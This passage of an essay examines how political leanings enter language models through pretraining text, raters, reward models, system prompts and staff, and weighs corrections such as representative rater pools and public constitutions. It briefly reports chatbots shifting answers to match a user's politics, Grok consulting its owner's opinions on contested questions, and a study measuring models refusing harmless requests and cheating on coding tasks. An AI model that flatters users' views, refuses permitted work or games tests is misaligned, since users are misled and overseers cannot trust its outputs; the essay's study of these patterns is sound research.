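Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, guarded against this by repeating each question in many wordings. They took 239 statements from voting advice tools in seven European countries and used six versions of each, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 instructions and ran each combination 30 times, which gives 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agrees with everything also agrees with the negations, so it scores near 0 on their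 scale from −1 to 1, and only a model that consistently takes the same side scores near −1 or 1.

Another solution is to avoid asking the model for its opinion, since few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked models to describe well-known people, with prompts like "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

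Averages can hide large differences between chatbots even when the questions are good. If chatbots are scored on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), three of them could average 5 for different reasons. One refuses to take a position, which auditors typically score as 5. Another gives everyone the same balanced answer. The third says 10 to liberals and 0 to conservatives.

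To tell such chatbots apart, Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants that were current in July 2026. In most of them, the user revealed a view on the topic in small talk, asked the question, then pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted declining to take a position as a separate result. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 moved towards the user's view, and Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six assistants gave every user the same firm answer.

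The developers' own audits would miss much of this. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, written in five versions with different slants, and Anthropic asks for opposing positions on paired prompts. Both audits vary the question rather than the user, and both stop after one answer. Timoneda also compared Grok 4.3 with the older Grok 3. Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals on abortion, but its average position had hardly changed.

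If a filter has given a model a political lean, the lean should appear even when the model knows nothing about the user. A model that mirrors its users' politics has a different problem, probably caused by raters preferring answers that agree with them. Someone who discusses politics with a model before testing it may therefore measure their own views.

### Models from different countries and companies

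Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, came from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. American models answering in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The American models also differed from one another, mainly on progressive values, with Google's Gemini close to the progressive end.

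The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. The researchers compared models by company and region, but they didn't measure what anyone at the companies believed. A Chinese developer probably hires mostly people who grew up in China and trains on more Chinese text than an American one does. It must also follow government rules requiring generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Hiring, training text and government rules would all push its model the same way, so the model's answers can't show which of them affected it. Buyl and colleagues list data curation, human feedback and system prompts among the choices that could give a model an ideology, intentionally or not.

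In the results on language, the same model judges politicians differently in Arabic and in English, although its owner and senior staff are the same in both cases. At least some of the variation between models' answers therefore has nothing to do with who runs the company. The developer might use different raters for each language, but the text available in each language is a more obvious cause.

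### The text a model learns from

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced one such cause from the source to the chatbot. China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles to print. They took about 530,000 of these articles, plus about 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and searched for long passages shared with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%.

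Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked those sites would still take in most of the material. This can happen without anyone at an AI company favouring the Chinese government, because developers want large amounts of easily obtained text, and many good publishers now restrict access to theirs while state media give theirs away. The Chinese government directs what its newspapers print, but a filter for free text brings it into American models. In Sober's terms, developers select for free text, which results in selection of state propaganda.

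To see whether the text would make a difference, the researchers gave extra pretraining to copies of Llama 2, an older Meta model originally trained on little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on state-controlled news that the government hadn't scripted, matched for topic and date, and a third on random Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two collections had weaker effects.

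Commercial models behave as this experiment would predict. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with the answers translated so that they couldn't tell which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the government 75% of the time on questions about China, and about half the time, as expected by chance, on other questions. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to governments where the press was less free. This cross-country result is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. Together, the studies are still good evidence that a filter no AI developer intended can affect a model's answers.

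Ceron and colleagues studied political text more broadly, using the training data of three families of open models with no training text in common. They had other models classify samples of that text and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every collection. They then compared the text's stance with the model's on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

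That is a high figure, but each correlation was calculated from only eight points. For the Falcon model, the 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.98, and for the Pythia model the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

A bigger problem is that the collections closely resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Suppose a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with its own training text, and that text correlates at 0.96 with another collection. The model's correlation with the other collection must then be between about 0.77 and 0.99, even though the model wasn't trained on it. The study shows that the web text used for training and the models both lean left. As the researchers say, it doesn't show that changing the text would change the model.

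The left lean of these collections also doesn't show that anyone filtered out right-wing text. The two least curated collections have 2.3 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, while the two more carefully curated ones have 1.8 and 1.7. If curators were discarding conservative pages, we would expect the more curated collections to lean further left. This is weak evidence because the collections draw on different sources, but the lean may just reflect what is on the web. To settle the question, a developer would need to publish how often left-leaning and right-leaning pages pass its quality filter.

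A model might also resemble its training text only because both resemble the public. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models' answers with both, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on which pollsters had surveyed Americans. Two early versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with their pretraining text. Most of the eight models tested showed no significant correlation with the public's answers. The models had to choose between two options, so the usual doubts about forced choices apply, though the researchers used six wordings of each question.

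They also tested whether one correlation was really larger than the other, which a reader can't judge by looking at the two numbers. Both involve the same model and the same questions, so they tend to rise and fall together. The Williams test allows for this:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₃) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₃)³ ) ]

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₃² + 2r₁r₂r₃

Here r₁ is the model's correlation with the text, r₂ its correlation with a group of people, r₃ the correlation between the text and those people, and n the number of questions. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a collection resembling its training text and at 0.48 with Democrats. If r₃ is 0.5, then t is about 0.33, far below the 2.05 needed for significance with 32 questions, so we can't tell whether the model is closer to its text or to Democrats. For OLMo, the correlation with the text was significantly higher.

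### The opinions that reward models favour

If raters gave a model its lean, the lean should show up in the reward model trained on their choices. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. It converted each set of scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The scores best matched the answers of people from the South with less formal education. The order of the groups was fairly similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

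This is surprising, given how many chatbots lean left on questionnaires. It doesn't show that less educated Southerners rated the answers, or even that the reward models agree with them, because Elle's measure gives a high score whenever two sets of percentages are close, even if the majorities are on opposite sides. Suppose a reward model scores "yes" 0.2 higher than "no", which converts to 55% yes and 45% no. A group that is 90% yes has the same majority answer but gets an alignment score of only 0.65, while a group that is 45% yes has the opposite majority and gets 0.90. Reward models with weak preferences will therefore seem closest to divided groups, which may be why groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matches.

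A reward model's lean may also come from its base model. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ in their values even when trained on identical ratings. More ratings narrow the gap, but slowly. In their experiments, largely closing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a gap remained between Alibaba's Qwen and the other two. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team used a method that preserves more of the base model.

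Testing whether the raters influenced a reward model requires training at least four, covering every combination of two base models and two rater pools. This separates differences caused by the raters, which appear between pools whichever base model is used, from differences due to the base model.

### Grok, where someone gave orders

In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described internal xAI training documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. The company told its raters, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to Business Insider, the training material also listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, including racism and Islamophobia. Raters following such instructions could push a model to the right even if they were all left-wing.

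xAI also changed Grok through its system prompt, the instructions a developer attaches to every conversation. In July 2025, the company told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views as long as they were substantiated, according to Fortune (2025). Within days, Grok had praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* recounts.

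Hiring and departures change a workforce over months or years, and those changes reach the model only through training. If a model starts to lean one way within a week of being given a new instruction, and leans less once the company withdraws that instruction, the instruction is almost certainly the cause. Instructions to raters are harder to detect from outside because their effects stay in the model until someone retrains it.

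The New York Times tested how well the orders worked by putting questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok, and FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the results. By July 11, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, even though Elon Musk had complained publicly that Grok was too "woke". Someone who looked only at the social questions could have concluded that xAI was ordering a left-wing model.

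Even at xAI, a model may have a lean that nobody ordered. Soon after its release in July 2025, Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, but not before answering uncontroversial ones such as the best type of mango. Its system prompt contained nothing about consulting him. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the programmer Simon Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. Self-selection among staff may also contribute, since a company known for opposing "woke" AI probably attracts people who agree, but no one has published a survey of xAI's staff.

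### When a lean matches none of its sources

Everything so far assumes that a model trained on left-leaning material will lean left. Terry (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. He trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from coastal American states when asked for its favourite sports team, and another to name teams from the South, using fewer than 100 examples for each. He expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

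Both retrained copies changed in much the same way. Asked to rate their support from 0 to 9, both gave higher ratings to gun rights and abortion than the original model did. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while both copies occasionally gave it a 1. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain that 1, the answers included a defense of the rating, a claim that it had meant 9, and an argument that marriage equality is a human right.

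Terry acknowledges that some of this is probably noise from a slightly damaged model. The original usually denied having opinions, so the copies may also have learned mainly to express opinions. He could check by training a third copy on favourite ice cream flavours. If its politics changed in the same way, the change would not be specific to sport.

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that deleting examples of an unwanted trait from supervised training data often works surprisingly poorly. So a model can have a lean that none of its sources share, and it can keep a lean after the developer removes the most likely source. Developers therefore have good reason to retrain the model and measure its values instead of inferring them from the people behind it.

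### One attribution from start to finish

OLMo 3 is a good model to practise on because outsiders can get its training text and its checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). Its answers favour a larger welfare state, as do those of the other models that Ceron and colleagues tested. Someone might suspect that this is because left-wing raters chose between its answers.

The place to begin is the training data. This table uses Ceron and colleagues' counts:

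| Stage | Share of documents with a political lean | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation between data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Late pretraining, on more carefully filtered text | 4.9% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Supervised training | 2.6% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference training | 2.3% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The next step is to ask each checkpoint the same questions. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model, which has had only pretraining, already leaned the same way as the later versions on the eight issues, though less strongly. Raters therefore can't have created the lean; at most, they strengthened it.

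The supervised examples are a more likely source. Few of them are political, but those few are far more lopsided than the pretraining text and favour a larger welfare state significantly more strongly. Results from other models also suggest that this stage matters. When Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama on WildChat, nearly all of the move towards neutral answers on immigration came in the first 9% of training. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the position in question, and the models trained on each collection moved towards that collection's most common stance.

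Comparing a base model with a later one can overstate how much its political lean grew. Base models are bad at following instructions and often give inconsistent answers, so their scores fall close to 0 whatever leanings they have. Some of the apparent growth may come from the model learning to answer questions. To separate that effect from the effect of political training examples, a tester could train the base model again on the same supervised examples without the political ones. If the lean grows just as much, the political examples weren't the main cause.

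Now the tester can vary the raters. It's worth checking first that there were any, because models write and score the answers in many widely used preference collections, as Bhatia and colleagues point out. If people did the rating, the tester should start from the supervised checkpoint and train it twice, with the same pairs of answers and the same method. One version uses ratings from the original pool and the other uses ratings from a pool that matches the public. Suppose the scores for supporting a larger welfare state, on the scale from −1 to 1, come out like this (the numbers are invented):

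| Version of the model | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | |
| After supervised training | 0.50 | + 0.30 |
| After preference training, raters matched to the public | 0.56 | + 0.06 |
| After preference training, original raters | 0.60 | + 0.04 |

The last change is measured from the row above it, so the make-up of the rater pool accounts for 0.04 of the final 0.60, or about 7%. The suspected effect is therefore real in this example, but small. Pretraining accounts for a third of the total and supervised training for half. The remaining 0.06 comes from preference training but would have happened with either pool, perhaps because of the answers raters had to choose from.

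The tester needs several training runs for each rater pool, because two runs on the same ratings won't produce identical models. Suppose the results of such runs have a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between one run from each pool then has a standard error of 0.028, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. With four runs for each pool, the standard error falls to 0.014, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the same gap.

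The result also depends on the training method. Bhatia and colleagues tested the most extreme possible change of raters, a reversal of every preference. They wrote pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and trained one copy of a model to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. With the reward-model method, support for immigration changed by 0.00 in one copy and −0.02 in the other, because this method penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. With direct preference optimisation, the copy trained to prefer support moved by 0.53. The other moved only part of the way towards opposition, because the method reinforces a model's existing views more easily than it reverses them. A third method, SimPO, raised support by 0.15. A training method could therefore almost cancel out the effect of a badly skewed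 rater pool.

The experiment by Ali and colleagues, which swapped real groups of raters, gives a more realistic estimate of the effect, about 3 to 5 percentage points for a complete replacement. Even with a clear effect, we would need pass rates to show that a filter had produced the pool.

The same design can test the influence of staff. Two groups with different views could independently write supervised examples or instructions for raters, and the tester could train a model on each set. This would probably be more informative than swapping raters, because supervised training seems to have so much influence. I know of no published experiment that has done this with a developer's own employees.

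### What closed models allow

Most people use models whose developers release neither the training data nor the checkpoints. Timoneda points out that outsiders usually can't tell which step produced such a model's behaviour, because a system prompt or an added filter can have the same effect as training. They can still reach some useful conclusions:

| Conclusion about a closed model | Can outsiders reach it? | How |
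|---|---|---|
| It leans a certain way | Yes | Ask in many wordings and count refusals |
| Its lean changed between versions | Yes, while both are available | Put the same questions to each |
| Its lean depends on the language | Yes | Translate the questions, and add control questions on other subjects |
| It trained on certain text | Sometimes | See whether it can complete distinctive phrases |
| An instruction caused the lean | Sometimes | Match published or leaked instructions to sudden changes |
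| A particular training stage caused the lean | Rarely | Normally needs the checkpoints |
| The choice of staff or raters caused the lean | No | Needs retraining with different people |

Waight and colleagues show how to test whether a model was trained on particular text. They found 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, gave several commercial models the first ten words of each, and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included state media, but this result alone doesn't show that it changed the opinions the models express.

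Outsiders can reject a suspicion about a closed model more easily than confirm one. For example, if a lean appears only in Russian, anyone who attributes it to the company's Californian staff needs to explain why it doesn't appear in English.

Developers can test their own models much more thoroughly. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised training, then compared them with the versions Google had released. Both versions of each model performed very similarly on safety tests, such as how often they refused harmless requests or cheated on a programming task. If political stances follow the same pattern, the people who choose Gemini's supervised examples influence those stances more than the people who rate its answers later. The researchers didn't test political stances, but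 they could do so by asking the same models different questions.

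## Changing a filter

A developer that dislikes a filter's effect can usually change the filter, but only by replacing it with another. A research team can pay 1,500 new raters about £16,000 in total, while turning down an investor can cost a company billions. The evidence is strongest for changes to ratings and written rules, and weakest for changes to hiring.

### Recruiting different raters

The obvious way to fix an unrepresentative rater pool is to recruit raters who match the people the model will serve. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023 and scored the answers. The British and American groups roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity, but the full sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone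 in it spoke English.

The researchers then simulated how a panel's make-up affects the model it chooses. They drew panels of up to 100 Americans at random, had each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller panels more often chose a model that suited people worse, and so did all-male panels. All-White panels of 100 seemed to do better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but they left non-White people worse off. A developer that judged panels only by average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panels.

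The most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others, so no panel could have found one model that most people preferred. Kirk and colleagues simulated the choice between finished models and didn't retrain any.

A cheaper correction is to keep the existing raters and count some of them more heavily. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. Of the Outlier workers whom Oxford Economics surveyed, 84% had a degree, twice the share in the American workforce. To match the workforce, a developer would give each graduate a weight of 42/84 = 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 58/16 = 3.6. This makes the results less precise, because 16% of the raters now carry 58% of the weight. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted raters who would be just as precise:

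effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 of these raters, it comes to about 430. Reweighting also assumes that the non-graduates who took the job think like those who didn't. If they took it because they're excited about AI, giving them more weight won't add the views of sceptics, and reweighting can't represent a group that has no raters.

González Barman and colleagues argue that individual raters don't have to be balanced, because balance can come from a mix of people with clear and different views. But those people need answers that differ enough to disagree about, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that they seldom get them. For this Meta study, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers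 that differed in values, such as religious or secular comfort after a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 leading models were nearly all secular and individualistic, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

When a model wrote sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, so devout raters would rarely have had one to choose. Asking the model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

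This simple change had a large effect on training. The researchers tried to teach models each of four sets of values, using either ordinary answers or the more varied ones. After fine-tuning on ordinary answers, a model expressed the intended values better than the original model only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With varied answers, it did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that the choice of answers matters, but it doesn't show what a human panel would have taught the model, because GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results.

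Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The raters were 3,603 paid annotators, not the 15,000 survey respondents. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, compared with £9 for PRISM raters. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can preserve their disagreements. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, preserving disagreement mattered more than the choice of group.

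### Simulated raters

Hiring thousands of people is slow, so a developer might instead tell a model to rate answers as, say, a Black woman would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this on 23 open-weight models. The test used 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who judged how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were on a five-point scale. For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the five points with the ratings given by the group named in the prompt.

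When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings came closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Naming a group slightly improved the base models' match with every group. In the instruction-tuned models, the kind developers normally use as judges, it improved the match for White people and men but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The match worsened most for Black women's ratings of offensiveness, by the equivalent of moving about 35% of the model's probability one point further from their real ratings.

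The next table shows what went wrong, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group named in the prompt | Quality rated | Group's real difference from the average rater | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | Offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | Politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The women in the data found the texts about as offensive as everyone else did, but the models rated the texts as more offensive when told to answer as a woman, and seem to have applied a stereotype. Larger models did no better. The study covers three tasks in English and none of the leading commercial models, so newer systems may do better. But simulation worked worst for some of the groups a developer would most want to add to a rater pool, so simulated raters are a poor substitute for people.

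### Rules written with the public

A developer can also ask the public what the rules should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults in 2023. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without that rule had produced poor data. They assumed that this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. If that figure is a fair guide, though, the rule could have excluded about four in ten adults, probably including many with little interest in AI.

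Participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on the 275 that remained after moderators had removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training couldn't fulfil. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement:

score = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

The cutoff was about 0.72. A statement with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.67 and fails, even though more than 80% of people would support it if the groups were equal in size. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller group better than a simple vote would, but it doesn't give that protection to a minority too small to form its own group.

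Requiring wide agreement also removes the questions on which people differ most, so the developer or the model itself must settle them some other way. People may also agree less than they appear to. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026) found in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that people who all want a truthful model can hold conflicting ideas of truthfulness.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each text and kept everything else the same. The two models performed about equally well in mathematics and language, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Their political leanings didn't measurably differ, but the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like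 those of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, merged similar ones and set the cutoff so that the public text would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. Anthropic then decided what to do with the result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle, on respect for disability rights, from this work. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the experiment showed public input can work, but argues that Anthropic's constitution still lacks democratic authority.

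OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers rather than write rules. All of them could read English, and roughly a third were in the United States. For each of up to 20 invented prompts, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. A model's rankings of the same answers, based on the Model Spec, matched theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

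Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reproduces one change. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience whatever the politician, party or campaign, and OpenAI (2025) included it in the October version of the Spec. According to the summary, OpenAI turned down a popular request for political messages tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass targeting, and postponed another, for adult erotica, until it had better safeguards.

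The exercise therefore changed the text, but OpenAI's account includes no measurement of whether a model's answers changed. Participants never saw the final proposals, and OpenAI has since said that representatives of several departments approve all updates. The public wanted a more permissive model in all three cases, and OpenAI accepted the mildest request. A change that the public wanted but that cost OpenAI money would be better evidence of public influence.

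Summarising opinions can also filter them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the standards that the same participants had set for good answers. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one standard required relevant Islamic context and another ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The condensed version, which keeps at most four compatible standards per prompt, contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool. Both versions predicted people's choices between new answers about equally well, a little over 60% of the time, so a test of average accuracy wouldn't show that minority views were missing.

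### Hiring, dissent and departures

The usual way to make hiring fairer is the structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a written scale. The psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that structured interview scores have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. These estimates are good evidence about performance but not about values. If the scale rewards a particular outlook, a structured interview will select for it more consistently than an unstructured one. Predictable questions are also easier to rehearse, which matters at a company whose applicants already pay for coaching.

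Changing who applies may achieve more. In the earlier invented example, neutral interviews would have lowered the share of staff who hold the view from 60% to 50%. If instead the interviews had stayed the same but 20% of applicants had held the view, as in the profession, the odds would have been 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.56, a share of 36%. Reaching those applicants means advertising outside the usual networks and persuading people who distrust AI companies to join one. A company can't simply set quotas for opinions, and California law restricts employers' control over their employees' politics.

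Protecting dissent should slow the departure filter by giving critics a reason to stay. For example, a developer could let staff attach anonymous objections to a proposed rule and require the person who approves it to reply in writing. This takes time and increases the risk of leaks. Staff also have to believe that objecting is safe, which may be hard at OpenAI after the firings of October 2026.

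Whistleblower law offers little protection to people who report a filter on values. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The Act counts a danger as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would not protect someone who revealed that a contractor was dropping raters for their opinions on immigration.

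In August 2026, the European Union was due to begin protecting people who report breaches of its AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed nationwide protection for people who report AI security flaws or violations.

The law on non-disparagement terms has a similar gap. California forbids severance agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work, and federal rules bar companies from obstructing reports to the securities regulator. Neither rule guarantees that a former employee can talk about a developer choosing like-minded raters, because that is generally lawful. A developer could drop non-disparagement terms voluntarily, as OpenAI did for most former staff in 2024, though more critics might then leave.

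### Votes and disclosure

A developer can sell shares without votes, but then others control the company. At Anthropic, control went mostly to the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This protects the company from an investor who wants a more profitable and less careful model, but outside shareholders can't correct the founders if the founders' own priorities change.

Disclosure is less demanding and doesn't change who has control. For example, SoftBank's published condition let outsiders see the pressure on OpenAI before it restructured. Listed companies generally have to reveal their largest shareholders and most important contracts, but not informal requests from investors. A developer could keep a public log of every request from an investor or large customer to change how its model behaves. Some customers would object, and others would avoid the log by making their requests by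 phone, so it would work best if an auditor could question staff.

### Who chooses the correction

A representative panel can still be wrong. *Position* (2026) points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, and argues that a fair process doesn't guarantee good rules. People can also misjudge their own interests. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want humanlike chatbots despite evidence that these can do harm. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that the preferences a survey or rating task collects don't necessarily match what is good for people.

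Even a representative sample of a thousand people, picked by a survey company, has no obvious right to decide how a chatbot discusses abortion with everyone else. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes rules that the public adopts openly, with published reasons and a way to amend them, and warns that without the right conditions a constitution would "read as ceremony". Adopting rules this way would give them a better claim to authority, but it could also give governments more power over what models say, as China's rules on generated content have done.

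Every correction in this section also depended on someone's choices. Meta's researchers decided which values the answers should vary on, Anthropic's decided how much agreement a rule needed, and OpenAI's wrote the prompts. The results therefore shouldn't be called neutral, but that doesn't justify keeping the old filter, which someone also chose, often without recording why. *Position* notes that a model trained on ordinary ratings reflects whichever preferences the developer happened to sample within its budget.

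A developer can test how much its own choices matter by running the same exercise in two defensible ways, such as with a stricter and a looser cutoff, and training a small model on each result. If the two models answer questions about immigration differently, the cutoff has affected answers that the company might otherwise attribute to the public. The right design depends on which of Coyne's three roles the panel has. Where no design can satisfy most people, a developer could offer several sets of defaults, an idea OpenAI has raised, though the developer would still choose which sets to offer.

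### Figures a developer would have to publish

Outsiders could check most of these filters if developers published the figures below. If a team is so small that its figures would identify individuals, an independent auditor could examine them instead.

- **Training text:** the share of pages that the quality filter keeps, by language, country and political lean.
- **Raters:** the numbers who pass and fail each test and later check, by country, education and answers to a standard values questionnaire, with the number of comparisons each group supplies.
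- **Ratings:** how many people judge each item, how often they disagree, what the developer does when they disagree, and what share of ratings comes from models, with the models' names.
- **Written rules:** who drafted and approved each change, and how many public proposals the company accepted and rejected.
- **Hiring:** anonymous survey results for applicants, for recruits on their first day and for the same recruits two years later, with separate figures for the teams that shape training.
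- **Departures:** yearly exit rates for those teams, the earlier survey answers of people who left and people who stayed, and the number of former staff under non-disparagement terms.
- **Funding:** votes and board seats by holder, written conditions attached to investments, and revenue by type of customer.
- **The model:** its answers to a fixed set of contested questions after each stage of training.
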